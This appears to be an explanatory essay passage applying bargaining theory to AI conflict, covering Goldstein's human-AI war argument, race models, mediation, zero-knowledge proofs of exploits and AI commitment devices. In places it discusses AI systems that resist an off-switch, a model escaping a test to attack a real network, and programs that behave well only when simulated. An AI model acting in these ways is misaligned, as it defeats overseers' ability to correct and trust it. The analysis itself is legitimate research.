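In this example, both sides have read the same reports and neither has a secret, but they disagree about what the results mean for a defended network. A could settle the disagreement by attacking B's real network, but that would start the fight they want to avoid.

If the two sides were equally unsure and both put A's chance of winning at 0.5, they could agree on a lottery without knowing A's true strength. Poor measurement therefore hinders settlement only when the two sides interpret the results differently or one has better tests than it admits.

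### From uncertainty to war

The philosopher Simon Goldstein makes a related argument in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He imagines AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours, and uses Fearon's bargaining model to ask whether the two sides could agree on who would win a war.

He thinks humans and AI systems would find it unusually hard to agree on each side's odds of winning a war between them. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. There has never been such a war, and it might be fought over computer networks more than territory. Biological weapons might have no effect on machines. AI systems also behave unpredictably in new situations, and even their developers have little insight into how they reach decisions.

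Goldstein accepts that this isn't enough, since both sides might find the outcome equally hard to predict and still agree on the odds. He adds that humans and AI systems may interpret the same evidence differently, and that each side could bluff more effectively when the other knows so little. He also expects many people to assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools. Such people would put humanity's chance of winning at 100% and see no need to offer anything. This seems the most plausible of his reasons, because the Americans made a similar mistake about China in 1950. But better evidence might not change the minds of people who had ruled out the possibility that AI systems would disobey.

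Goldstein recommends better tests of militarily relevant abilities, war games involving AI, research into how models work internally, and AI systems that analyse evidence more as humans do. These could bring the two sides' estimates of their odds of winning closer together, but the estimates might not stay accurate for long. If an AI would win with probability 0.4 today and 0.7 next year, people have little reason to trust a bargain based on 0.4. Some disputes would be about strength itself, such as whether AI systems must have an off-switch. He thinks compromise on such questions is unusually difficult. A lottery could settle the dispute without a compromise, but an AI that lost would have to let people install the switch.

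Other researchers are more concerned with states fighting each other over AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree about how serious that danger is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks. Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states can't tell how far their rivals have got. States can count each other's missiles, but progress in AI is mostly in data, code and private computing centres.

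Kreps would therefore prefer fast development that rivals can observe, for example through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She admits that a country may put itself at a disadvantage if it is open while its rival stays secretive. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies to neglect safety and security. He also warns that companies are far from able to stop a capable state from stealing their models. If B stole Astra without A noticing, A would overestimate its advantage, as Washington did for a time after Walker's spying.

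Karl Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more than what it can do. If they expect a rival to become far more powerful, they may attack its computing centres or researchers before that happens. He stresses that they must also think an attack will work and be worth the consequences. China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive early work and then copy or steal the results.

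James Fearon, whose bargaining model Goldstein uses, is the collection's most sceptical contributor. He doubts that AGI would let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, partly because nobody could test such an attack realistically. If both sides keep their nuclear weapons, the losses from war may exceed the value of anything they are disputing. If the combined losses were twice the value of the prize, no disagreement about AI could rule out a settlement, because two estimates of A's chance of winning can't differ by more than 1.

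That reassurance fails if A's leaders wrongly believe that an AI system can stop B from launching its missiles, since they will then expect to lose little. Fearon may be right about the technology but too optimistic that leaders will judge it correctly.

### When knowing makes a race more dangerous

So far, better information has mostly helped the two sides agree. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that it can also make things much worse. In their model, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology, and each decides how much performance to give up for safety. The winner uses the technology, which works safely with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety. Otherwise, a disaster leaves both states with nothing.

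A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − η if its rival does, where η measures how hostile the two are. The model also includes "decisiveness", which is how reliably the state with the better performance wins. When decisiveness is low, luck matters more.

The next table applies their formulas to a fully decisive race with η at 0.9. The leading state has a capability of 1.

| Capability of the other state | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own capability | Risk of disaster if both capabilities are public |
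|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 47% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 47% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 47% | 89% |

If the leading state can't see its rival's capability, it chooses the same level of safety however close the rival is. If it can see that the rival is far behind, it can be completely safe. If it sees that the rival is close, both states give up almost all safety to gain a slight advantage. Publishing capabilities therefore reduces the risk in some races and increases it in others.

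Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is, on average, more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In one of their examples, public knowledge becomes more dangerous when a performance lead of 0.1 gives the leader about a 65 per cent chance of winning. When luck matters more, a state gains too little from cutting safety to make it worthwhile, even against a close rival.

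They also found that a race is at least as dangerous when each state privately knows its own capability as when neither state knows even its own. Better testing could therefore increase the risk if A learned more about its own models and told nobody else. This result assumes that the states have no other reason to test, such as finding out how to prevent a disaster.

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". He hoped the United States would think itself too far behind to compete. His bluff raised American estimates of Soviet strength, and the US Air Force thought the Soviets might have hundreds of missiles by 1959. But it led to an arms race instead of concessions. The Americans built their own missiles quickly, and by 1961 they had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4.

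The Soviet Union was only slightly ahead when it launched Sputnik in 1957, a real demonstration of its strength. The Americans sped up their own programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not provoke its rivals into a race. These cases fit the model, but they differ in many other ways. For example, South Africa had no rival that was both close behind and able to build a bomb quickly.

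In the model, the states can only race. If they could bargain, learning that they were close would be useful. With capabilities of 1 and 0.9 and the numbers above, racing is worth about 0.11 to the leader and 0.01 to the other state, because disaster is so likely. If they instead drew lots at even odds for the right to build the technology, and the winner built it with complete safety, each could expect 0.55. The loser would have to stop its own work, though, and the winner would have to resist saving time by neglecting safety once it had no competitor to fear. (The second promise is easier to keep, since the winner would gain nothing from haste.)

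### An adviser that makes silence suspicious

A state might ask an AI system or an outside evaluator to prove its strength to others. Mattsson and colleagues give an example in which the mere existence of such an adviser hurts the state it is meant to help.

A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker doesn't know which. The attacker can launch a major attack, a minor one or none. The table shows what each side gets.

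| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | Defender gets 0, attacker −2 | Defender gets −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | Defender gets 2, attacker 1 | Defender gets 2, attacker 2 |
| No attack | Defender gets 3, attacker 2 | Defender gets 3, attacker 0 |

Without an adviser, the attacker does best on average with a minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether it is strong or weak. Now suppose an AI adviser can publicly prove whether the defender is strong or weak, and tries to help the defender. If the defender is strong, the adviser proves it and the attacker stays away, so the defender gets 3. If the adviser stays silent, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

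The same unravelling earlier allowed two sides to settle, but here it causes an attack because the players can't bargain. A major attack on a weak defender is worth only 1 more to the attacker than a minor one, while the defender loses 12. If the defender could pay the attacker slightly more than 1 and trust it to keep its word, both would do better than with a major attack.

Mattsson and colleagues point out that the defender would also be safe if the adviser could commit never to speak. The adviser must commit before it learns that the defender is strong, because afterwards it can do better by proving that strength.

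The example fits the AI companies only loosely. The attacker must know that the adviser can prove the defender's strength and that the adviser has no other reason to keep quiet. In 2026 an American company might stay silent about a model because the model was weak, unfinished or too dangerous to discuss. If outside evaluators routinely certified every company's models, B could draw firmer conclusions from a missing result.

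### Evaluators and government talks

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who would work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) that Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. On 29 September six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House agreement that includes outside auditors.

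An evaluator inside a company could test unreleased models, compare harnesses and switch off the filters that restrict the public version. That would make it much harder for the company to exaggerate its model's abilities or be mistaken about them. It would help B only if the evaluator could share its findings with B and B believed them. Otherwise A would just have better private information, which can make a race more dangerous in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

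After a summit, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China had agreed on a new channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Axios described the plan in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). As of early October, the two governments still used different names for the dialogue.

An incident report could reveal strength even if that is not its purpose. If A told B that one of its models had broken out of a test and attacked a real network, B would learn something about what the model can do. The report would embarrass A, so B would have more reason to believe it than a boast. But A would also have reason to delay the report or leave out how the model did it.

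If A instead used the dialogue to show B a test result privately, other countries could not learn from it, which would limit copying. A would still suffer any exposure loss from B's own response, such as B disconnecting the systems that the test showed the model could enter.

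## Mediators and cryptographic proofs: showing strength without its source

To agree on lottery odds, B needs to know A's chance of winning, but not what makes it high. A could therefore try to share its chance of winning and keep the reasons secret. It could confide in a mediator who tells B only which odds to accept, or give B a cryptographic proof that it has the strength it claims.

### What a mediator can hide

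Mediators took part in 30 per cent of international crises from 1918 to 2001, and in 46 per cent of those after 1990, according to a count cited by Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) in *Mediation and Peace*. Many mediators meet each side separately and keep what they hear to themselves, as Henry Kissinger did in the Middle East in the early 1970s. Hörner and colleagues asked whether such a mediator could prevent wars without money, information of its own, or the power to enforce a deal.

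In their model, each side is strong or weak and knows only its own type. Suppose that half of all states are strong and that war destroys 30% of the prize's value. A strong side always beats a weak one, and two equals have the same chance of winning. War is worth 0.7 of the prize to a strong side that meets a weak one, nothing to the weak side, and 0.35 to each of two equals. If the two sides exchange no information, they can keep the peace at most half the time.

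Talking helps, but a weak side will claim to be strong unless the claim carries some risk. So the talks must sometimes break down when both sides claim strength, even though two strong sides would prefer an even draw to a war. The formulas of Hörner and colleagues give the following best results for open talks and for a mediator who hears each side in private.

| | Open talks | Private reports to a mediator |
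|---|---|---|
| Both weak | Even odds | Even odds |
| One strong, one weak | 0.7 for the strong side | 0.7 for the strong side 5 times in 8, otherwise even odds |
| Both strong | Even odds 1 time in 5, otherwise war | Even odds half the time, otherwise war |
| Chance of peace | 80% | 87.5% |

In open talks, a weak side that admits its weakness gets only 0.3 against a strong opponent, who now knows that war is worth 0.7 and won't accept less. A mediator can sometimes hide the admission and recommend even odds. The weak side then loses less by being honest, so the mediator needs fewer breakdowns to discourage bluffing.

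The strong side accepts even odds because it can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. The mediator recommends even odds to some unequal pairs and to some pairs in which both sides are strong, so a strong side that receives this recommendation puts the chance of a weak opponent at three in seven. At that chance, war is worth 0.5 on average, the same as the draw.

An arbitrator with the power to impose terms would give the strong side 0.625 against a weak one every time, which the strong side would refuse if it could. The mediator reaches the same average by sometimes recommending 0.7 and sometimes 0.5, and the strong side accepts both. Hörner and colleagues prove that in their model a mediator who cannot enforce terms prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who can.

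That proof covers a divisible prize, where each side keeps the share it agreed to. If the prize is indivisible, the mediator can get the two sides to agree to a lottery but still needs somebody to enforce the result.

The mediator must also be willing to walk out. When both sides report that they are strong, the mediator knows that both would accept a draw at even odds, but half the time it must leave them to fight. If they expected it to relent, every weak side would claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues argue that without this commitment, mediators do no better than open talks. Professional mediators may want to protect a reputation for walking out, but a foreign minister would find it hard to leave when staying could stop a war immediately.

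Even the best mediator in the example fails one time in eight. Some failure is expected, because Fey and Ramsay's theorem also covers mediators. In other work, they found that private meetings have no advantage over open talks if the secret is how much each side minds fighting. The mediator's discretion helps only with secrets about strength, because only those change what war is worth to the other side.

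Private meetings don't always help with secrets about strength either. If only a third of states are strong, a bluffer will usually meet a weak opponent, so bluffing is more tempting, the mediator has to walk out more often, and the chance of peace falls to 78 per cent. In this case the mediator's recommendations also reveal everything, and open talks could do just as well.

### What the recommended odds give away

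A recommendation is evidence about strength. In the example where half of the states are strong, a side that hears "0.3" knows that its opponent is strong. A weak side that hears "even odds" can raise its estimate of the probability that its opponent is weak from 1/2 to 8/11.

In the model this affects only whether the two sides accept, because knowing the opponent's type doesn't help anyone fight. But learning that the opponent has a secret weapon can help. In the opening example, B thinks A would win with probability 0.4. If a mediator recommends odds of 0.75, B learns that A has something worth far more than B had supposed, and may start looking for it. B still doesn't know what it is, so the exposure loss should be closer to the loss from demonstrating a stealth aircraft than to the loss from explaining how it works. Still, A can't get good odds from a mediator without making B suspicious.

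If the mediator could check the reports, nobody could bluff, the walkouts would serve no purpose, and every pair in the example would settle. But A would have to show the mediator its secret and trust it not to tell B. Few governments would do that after the UN inspections of the 1990s, whose teams included CIA officers.

### Mediation in the laboratory

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the model on 144 people, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. In each round the computer paired players at random and secretly made each one strong or weak. Each pair then tried to divide 100 points, which shrank to 70 if they failed to agree. The payoffs were the same as in the example above.

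Each player played several versions of the game. In one, the two players sent each other messages about their strength and then made demands. In another, they sent the messages to a computer that followed the best programme from the theory. This programme stayed on a screen in the room for everyone to read. In a third, another player acted as the mediator and could recommend anything. Players had an even chance of being strong in half of the sessions and a one-in-three chance in the rest.

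| | Half of players strong | A third of players strong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it to their opponent | 31% | 30% |
| Weak players who admitted it to a human mediator | 38% | 49% |
| Weak players who admitted it to the computer | 57% | 64% |
| Peace with open talks | 57% | 49% |
| Peace with a human mediator | 50% | 40% |
| Peace with the computer | 55% | 46% |
| Peace with the computer, in theory | 87.5% | 78% |

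Players were much more honest with the computer than with each other, as the theory predicts, but peace was no more frequent. Many weak players still claimed to be strong, so the computer ended the mediation more often than it would have if everyone had been honest. When half of the players were strong, strong players who had reported truthfully also rejected more than a third of the even splits the computer recommended.

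Strong players had some reason to refuse even splits. The programme gives them exactly as much from an even split as from war, but only if weak players are honest. If 40 per cent of weak players claim to be strong, a strong player who receives an even split is slightly more likely to be facing a weak one than the theory assumes, and war is worth about 0.51 instead of 0.5. Casella and colleagues prove that any lying, however rare, makes it best for strong players to refuse every even split. In the experiment, strong players still accepted nearly 60 per cent of even splits, probably because accepting lost them so little.

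This fragility affects only mediation that hides one side's weakness from the other, but only this kind can do better than open talks. The fragility also matters because, according to Casella and colleagues, Meirowitz and others had singled out this kind of mediation as the one institution that would not encourage states to build larger armies before a dispute.

A mediator could accept a slightly lower chance of peace to make its recommendations less vulnerable to lying. Suppose it recommends even odds to only one unequal pair in five, and to 36 per cent of strong pairs. By the same formulas, the chance of peace is then 84 per cent if everyone is honest. War is worth only about 0.48 to a strong side that receives even odds, so accepting is still the better choice until about four in ten weak sides lie. Nobody seems to have tested this version in a laboratory.

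Unlike the students, who had 20 rounds of practice, governments have advisers who can work out when to accept. But governments don't have a published programme to consult, and they have more reason than the students did to suspect that their opponent is lying to the mediator. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people tell a discreet mediator more, but it doesn't support the hope that this alone produces more settlements.

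### Proving that two things match

If A could prove its strength to B directly, it would not need to trust a mediator with the secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a claim is true without learning anything else. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s that such proofs are possible.

A simple example uses marbles. A has two closed cups, each holding 30 marbles, and wants to show B that the numbers match without revealing them. A secretly puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. B tosses a coin to decide which cup A empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles and finds 100 in each. B now has some evidence that the cups matched, but can't work out from the totals how many marbles each cup held.

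If the cups had held 30 and 20, A could have put 70 and 80 marbles into the buckets and hoped that the coin paired them the right way. This would fail half the time. After five rounds with freshly filled buckets, a cheat has only a 3 per cent chance of going undetected.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston applied the same idea to nuclear disarmament in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle a hundred warheads. Inspectors want to be sure that the country hands over real warheads, but it won't let them see the design. Under earlier proposals, a machine would have measured each warhead and displayed only "pass" or "fail". Glaser, Barak and Goldston object in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such machines make inspections much more complex and are hard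 to certify. The inspectors have to trust that the machine isn't rigged, and the country has to trust that it doesn't leak its measurements.

In the new procedure, no instrument records the secret. The two sides start with a reference warhead that both accept as genuine. The host prepares sets of detectors that form a bubble when a neutron hits them, and secretly loads them with bubbles in the pattern of a photographic negative, with fewer bubbles where the warhead would let more neutrons through. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test. A beam of neutrons then passes through each object to the detectors behind it. If the object under test matches the reference, the new bubbles fill in the negative, every detector ends up with about the same total, and the inspector sees a blank picture. If somebody has removed material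 from the object, the inspector sees a shape.

Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. The 2014 results came from computer simulations, in which the procedure distinguished well between complete objects and ones with material missing. Sébastien Philippe of Princeton and colleagues, including Glaser and Goldston, later carried out the procedure with real equipment. According to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*, they showed that objects could be compared without revealing sensitive information about them.

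Governments have had little use for the method so far. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a 2015 American Physical Society newsletter article, reported relatively little progress since the original paper, and little need for any. Goldston described the situation as "Wait and Hurry Up", reversing the army saying. He also thought the two countries should develop the equipment together, so that each would recognise it when it arrived for an inspection.

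The method limits what an inspection exposes, and that exposure is the problem behind Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. But the method can only confirm what an object is. Iraq had to show that it had no banned weapons, and matching any number of objects could not have shown what was in Saddam's palaces.

### Proving that a program can be exploited

Computer scientists can build similar proofs about programs. A converts a claim such as "this program, run on my secret input, produces this result" into a very large system of equations made of additions and multiplications. B then checks a proof that A knows numbers that satisfy the equations. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026), a paper on testing the software that builds such proofs, notes that B can check the proof in milliseconds even if the original computation took hours.

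An exploit suits this kind of proof well because it is an input that makes a program do something it shouldn't. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that turns a program's public source code into a statement to prove. A supplies its exploit as a secret input. The tool simulates the program step by step on a simplified computer with two flags, one showing whether the run was valid and the other whether it triggered a flaw. B learns the flags' final values, but not the input or where in the program the flaw lies.

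Simulating every instruction at every step would make the statement enormous, so much of the work went into shrinking it. Some earlier tools saved effort by publishing how many times each loop in the program could run, but that number can be a clue to the flaw. Cuéllar and colleagues found shortcuts that use only what is already public about the program, though they still had to divide up the code of some programs by hand.

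They also had to be strict about what counts as a flaw. Ordinary security tools warn that a program may leak secrets, and programmers can tolerate some false alarms. B can't tolerate any, because a bluffer could pass one off as an exploit. So their tool reports a leak only when it is certain that the input causes one, at the risk of missing some.

Cuéllar and colleagues used it to prove that three known flaws existed in old versions of real software. One was Heartbleed, in the encryption software OpenSSL, and the others were in the graphics programs GRIT and FFmpeg. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025), a study of proof systems for the Ethereum blockchain, describes a similar use. Someone who has found a way to steal from a program on the blockchain can publish proof of the state before and after the theft and keep the steps in between private.

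A proof of this kind should persuade B that an exploit exists, but it also reveals which program is vulnerable. In 2026, that is a large hint, because B could afford to have an AI model search the program many times. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that a thousand runs of Anthropic's model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. The runs turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, one of the programs in the Cheesecloth tests, cost about $10,000. Even if B didn't find the same flaw, it could disconnect or replace the program.

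In the example where one exploit raises A's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8, A gains by revealing it only if B has less than a one in four chance of repairing the flaw in time. When showing the exploit itself would make repair nearly certain, a zero-knowledge proof can bring the chance of repair below one in four. The size of the reduction depends on how well B can search for the flaw.

A could make B's search for the flaw harder by proving only that it can exploit at least one program on a list of a hundred. Suppose B has time to examine ten of them, and would find the flaw half the time if it examined the right one. B's chance of repairing the flaw is then 5 per cent, and A's chance of winning falls only from 0.80 to 0.78. But B would no longer know whether A could exploit its missile control system or its image viewer, so the proof would raise B's estimate of A's chance of winning by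 less.

The proof also needs a program that both sides can read. If B's military software is secret, A can't prove anything about it without revealing that A has stolen a copy. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) covers the opposite case, where the program is secret and the requirement it meets is public. Its prototype proves that a program follows rules about its behaviour over time, such as eventually answering every request. A could use something like it to prove that a secret weapon's software follows certain rules, but proving that the software will defeat B's defences would also require information about those defences.

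All these proofs depend on the software that builds them. If that software has an error, a dishonest A might be able to prove something false, and a state that is good at finding flaws is most likely to find the error.

### Sealed claims

A simpler method is to publish a hash of the secret document. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document with a standard formula. Nobody can work back from the string to the document, or write a second document that gives the same string. If A publishes the hash today and the document next year, anyone can check that A already had the document when it published the hash and hasn't changed it since.

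When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than 99 per cent of the flaws that the model had found were still unpatched, so it couldn't describe them without helping attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published hashes of documents describing some of the flaws and exploits. They promised to replace each hash with its document once the repair process was over, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. One 56-character hash stands for a flaw in an unnamed program that keeps the customers of a cloud computing service separate from each other.

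Until A publishes the document, nobody can tell from its hash what it contains. Anyone can publish the hash of an unrelated document and claim that it is an exploit. If Anthropic had done so, it would have been embarrassed within months, which is a reason to believe the company. The prospect of embarrassment months later would not deter a government that expects a war next week.

Random checks could make hashes more useful in bargaining. Suppose A publishes a hundred hashes and says that each one is of a real exploit. B picks ten at random, and A has to reveal the exploits behind them. If half of the hundred were fakes, the chance that all ten would be real is less than one in a thousand. So if all ten are real, B can be fairly sure that A has dozens more, and A has revealed only a tenth of its stock. This resembles the inspector's random choice of detectors in the warhead test. One drawback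 is that A can't keep its best exploits from being picked. Another is that the revealed exploits may contain clues to the rest.

### Calculating the odds from secret inputs

Proofs and opened hashes show B what A has, but not how likely A is to win. An exploit might fail when used or give access to a system that turns out not to matter, and the result also depends on A's other secrets and on B's. To get a single probability from all this, the two sides need a formula they both accept.

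If two rivals had a formula for the odds of a war, they would not have to show each other the numbers that go into it. Cryptographers have general methods that let two parties each enter secret numbers into a calculation and learn only the answer. The 2014 warhead paper suggests that its physical technique could also perform "comparisons or computations on personal or confidential data" without measuring the data first, but it does not propose calculating the odds of a war this way.

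The result of such a calculation would reveal some information. In the earlier example, a state with three exploits had a 0.75 chance of winning and a state with two had a 0.70 chance. If the number of exploits were A's only secret, B could work it out from the odds. B would then know that it was vulnerable, though not which exploits A had.

The two sides could avoid even that by having the calculation also run the lottery and reveal only the winner. In the example, A has a one-third chance of being strong, and would win a war with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.2 if weak. If both sides bind themselves to a hidden draw at A's true odds, a strong A gets 0.8 instead of 0.7 from war, and a weak A gets 0.2 instead of 0.1. B expects 0.6 instead of 0.5. Because A gains by agreeing whether it is strong or weak, B learns nothing from A's agreement. If A wins the draw, B will raise its estimate of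 the chance that A was strong from one third to two thirds, but the dispute will already be over.

This would solve the hardest case in the opening example, where A keeps its secret and fights. B learns nothing more before the prize has changed hands. Fey and Ramsay's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that either side can walk away after hearing the terms and that neither can prove its strength.

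Both of those assumptions are hard to avoid. B has to bind itself to a draw whose odds it will never see, which is easier to imagine between programs that can inspect one another than between governments. Each side's inputs also need proofs, or a weak A will enter the numbers of a strong one. Proofs of possession can stop a state from claiming exploits it doesn't have, and it has no reason to leave out the ones it does have. But a state would want to leave out its weaknesses, such as troops who won't fight, and cryptography can't prove that morale is good.

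Agreeing on the formula may be even harder. Two governments that read the same test results for an AI model can disagree about whether it would get past a network's defenses, and hiding the inputs doesn't resolve that disagreement. The formula also needs an entry for every secret that matters, and asking for an entry can give the secret away. If the American-led coalition had asked in 1990 for an entry on how well tanks could cross the desert west of Kuwait, Iraq could have inferred from the request alone that the coalition planned to attack through there.

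## AI negotiators that disclose only on agreed conditions

Computer programs that can read each other's code can check what a rival will do before agreeing to anything. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) asked what such programs could achieve if they could also choose which rivals to share private information with. Their main example is a country that can't prove its strength without also showing its rival where it is vulnerable.

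### A weak point that inspectors would see

In the example, which DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted from Slantchev and Tarar, A is either weak or strong. B makes one final offer, and the two sides fight if A refuses it. A also has a vulnerable point in one of two places, and B thinks each place is equally likely. B can make a sneak attack on either place, even after the two sides settle. If A lets inspectors in to measure its army, they will also find the vulnerable point.

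As in the opening example, A has a one-third chance of being strong, and it wins a war with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.2 if weak. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Suppose, again for illustration, that if B attacks the right place, B gains 0.1 and A loses 0.15, and that if B attacks the wrong place, B loses 0.2. Attacking without knowing the right place would lose B 0.05 on average, so B doesn't try it. If B knows the right place, it gains 0.1 by attacking.

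DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, a longer version of the paper, work out when war follows. B makes an offer that only a weak A will accept if it puts the chance that A is strong below

(p_strong − p_weak) / (p_strong − p_weak + c_A + c_B),

which is 0.75 with these numbers. Since the actual chance is one in three, B offers 0.1, and a strong A has three possible outcomes.

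| What a strong A does | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses inspection and fights | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Admits inspectors with no conditions | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Admits inspectors after B has bound itself to odds of 0.8 and no sneak attack | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If A admits inspectors with no conditions, B raises its offer to 0.7, A accepts, and B then attacks the weak point. A strong A therefore prefers to fight, even though it could prove its strength beyond doubt, so the unravelling described earlier never starts.

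In this model, A refuses an inspection if it would expose A to any loss from a sneak attack, because B makes the only offer and an inspected A gets no more than war was worth to it. If the two sides split the savings from peace evenly, A would accept an inspection as long as the weak point was worth less than 0.1 to it.

Here, B has to agree on the odds before the inspection and also promise not to attack the weak point. With the odds fixed at 0.8 but no such promise, B would still attack, and A would end up with 0.65.

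A would need no conditions if inspectors could measure its army without seeing the weak point, much as the United States could show what stealth aircraft did without showing how they did it. But being able to disclose part of a secret doesn't always help. In an example from the 2022 version, a village's warriors are camped somewhere on a mountain, and are tougher the higher they camp. An enemy without good information will land its paratroopers too far up, which suits a village whose warriors are low down. The village can prove any fact about the camp, but only villages with fairly high camps choose to. By DiGiovanni and Clifton's formulas, the others stay silent and fight, which happens about 62 per cent of the time.

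### Devices that read each other

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy uses "commitment devices". A device fixes in advance what its owner will do, depending on which device the other side has chosen. The idea is older, but their devices can also make disclosing a secret depend on the other side's device.

A and B each submit a device at the same time, without seeing the other's. Each device then examines the other. If B's device is the one A's device was looking for, A's device discloses A's strength and weak point, and the two devices carry out the agreement. They draw lots at odds of 0.8 if A is strong and 0.2 if A is weak, using a random signal that both sides trust, and B's device does not attack. Otherwise, A's device discloses nothing, refuses every offer and fights.

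If both sides promise "I will disclose if you will", the promises don't settle whether either discloses, because each depends on the other. A device can avoid this circularity by checking whether the other side is using a particular device, which it can do without waiting for the other side to disclose.

Keeping the secret from a rival who won't disclose matters as much as fighting that rival. An earlier design by the economists Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes also punished rivals who would not disclose, but its devices disclosed their own secrets whatever the rival did. In the example, such a device would show B the weak point and then go to war with B.

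Being able to prove strength also matters. In an earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, players could make binding commitments but could not prove anything about their types. A weak A could then copy a strong one, as in Fey and Ramsay's argument, so no agreement could give the strong one better terms. With conditional disclosure, B's device gives 0.8 only to an A that has proved it is strong.

### What the theorem promises

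The main result is a folk theorem, the name game theorists give to proofs that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. An outcome can be an equilibrium of the game with devices if it meets two conditions:

- The players could reach it by acting together, if they knew everyone's secrets and shared a random signal.
- Every type of every player expects at least as much from it as that type could secure while the others told it nothing and punished it as harshly as they could.

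The proof is that a player who submits a different device faces the punishment, which by the second condition leaves it no better off. DiGiovanni and Clifton also prove the converse, that every equilibrium meets both conditions.

One possible outcome is that peace is certain, even where no ordinary bargaining procedure could guarantee it. Many other outcomes are also possible, and they suit the two sides very differently.

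| Arrangement | Strong A | Weak A | B on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No devices, and B makes its final offer | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Devices, with odds equal to A's chance of winning | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Devices, with odds 0.05 lower | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Devices, on the worst terms for A | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

If the odds equal A's chance of winning, B does slightly worse than it would by making its final offer and risking a war, so B might prefer not to use devices if it has the choice. Odds 0.05 lower would make everyone better off, including a weak A.

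The last row is worse for A than an ordinary war. B's device can threaten both to fight and to make a blind sneak attack, which would take an average of 0.075 from A and 0.05 from B. The theorem treats such threats as credible because a device carries out its instructions even when they hurt its owner. It therefore guarantees that peace is possible, but not that the terms will be reasonable.

### Programs that simulate each other

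A computer program could serve as a commitment device. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. His program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different one.

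A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against one that behaves identically but has an extra space in its code. The devices in the folk theorem have the same drawback, so two countries that wrote their devices separately would probably end up at war even if both wanted the same agreement.

Caspar Oesterheld's alternative is a program that simulates the other player's program and copies what it does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability, ε, of cooperating without running a simulation. Eventually one of the simulated programs does this. The program simulating it copies that cooperation, and so does each program above it, up to the real players.

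DiGiovanni and Clifton extended this to players with secrets. Their program has to find out whether the other program will disclose and whether it will then play its agreed part. It also can't cooperate without checking, because it must learn A's type to know which odds they agreed on. Their solution lets both programs read the same random number at each level of simulation. If the number falls below ε at two successive levels, every simulation ends there, with each program disclosing and cooperating.

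The programs get no information about how many levels of simulation they are in. A program that could detect a simulation might behave well inside it and cheat in the real game.

Because the programs sometimes cooperate without checking, a cheat can exploit them. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that the cheat gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. If that payoff is 1, the limit is 0.23 when ε is 0.1 and 0.02 when ε is 0.01.

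A smaller ε makes the programs safer but slower. With ε at one in ten, the simulations go about 100 levels deep on average before they all end, and with ε at one in a hundred, about 10,000. Each level also starts several new simulations, so the calculation would be infeasible unless the programs stored answers and reused them. DiGiovanni and Clifton think neural networks could learn to make the decisions in their program, but they leave open how to do this.

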